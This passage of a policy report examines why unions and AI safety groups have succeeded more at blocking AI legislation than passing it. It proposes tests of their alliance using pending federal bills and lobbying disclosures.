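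Unions and AI safety groups have so far had more success blocking legislation together than passing it. They helped defeat preemption in July and December 2025, but no federal law that they wrote together has passed. In California, SB 1047 failed despite the actors' endorsement, and none of the three official sponsors of SB 53 was a union. The unions' own victories in California, including the seven AI bills that Newsom signed in 2026, did not depend on safety groups.

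Part of the reason is that defending existing law is generally easier than changing it, an advantage the Teamsters share. Coalitions are also easier to keep together when they are trying to stop a bill, because their members only have to agree that it is bad. To pass a bill, they have to agree on every clause, and each member can be tempted away before the vote.

### Bills that would test the alliance

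The next Congress could directly test the alliance between unions and AI safety groups if it takes up a bill that overrides state frontier AI laws but leaves state labour laws alone. If the AFL-CIO lobbied against that bill as hard as it did against the 2025 moratorium, it would be defending laws that offer its members no special benefit. If it stayed quiet, or accepted the override in return for a clause on workplace AI, the alliance would look like one of convenience. The federation might also oppose the bill because it expected a wider override to follow, so researchers would need to look at its private requests as well as its votes on resolutions.

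Federal lobbying reports usually give bill numbers, so they offer an easier test. A researcher could count how many unions listed the FRONTIER Act or Hawley and Blumenthal's bill in 2026 and 2027, and compare that with the number that listed bills on workplace surveillance. The same comparison for safety groups would show whether they lobby for workers or only sign their letters.

The best evidence that unions and AI safety groups can act together would be a union rejecting a job rule that legislators were ready to pass, because the legislators had removed the safety provisions from the package. The union would be giving up a direct gain for its members for the sake of a benefit spread across the public. No union has yet publicly done this over AI, though perhaps no legislator has yet offered such a deal.
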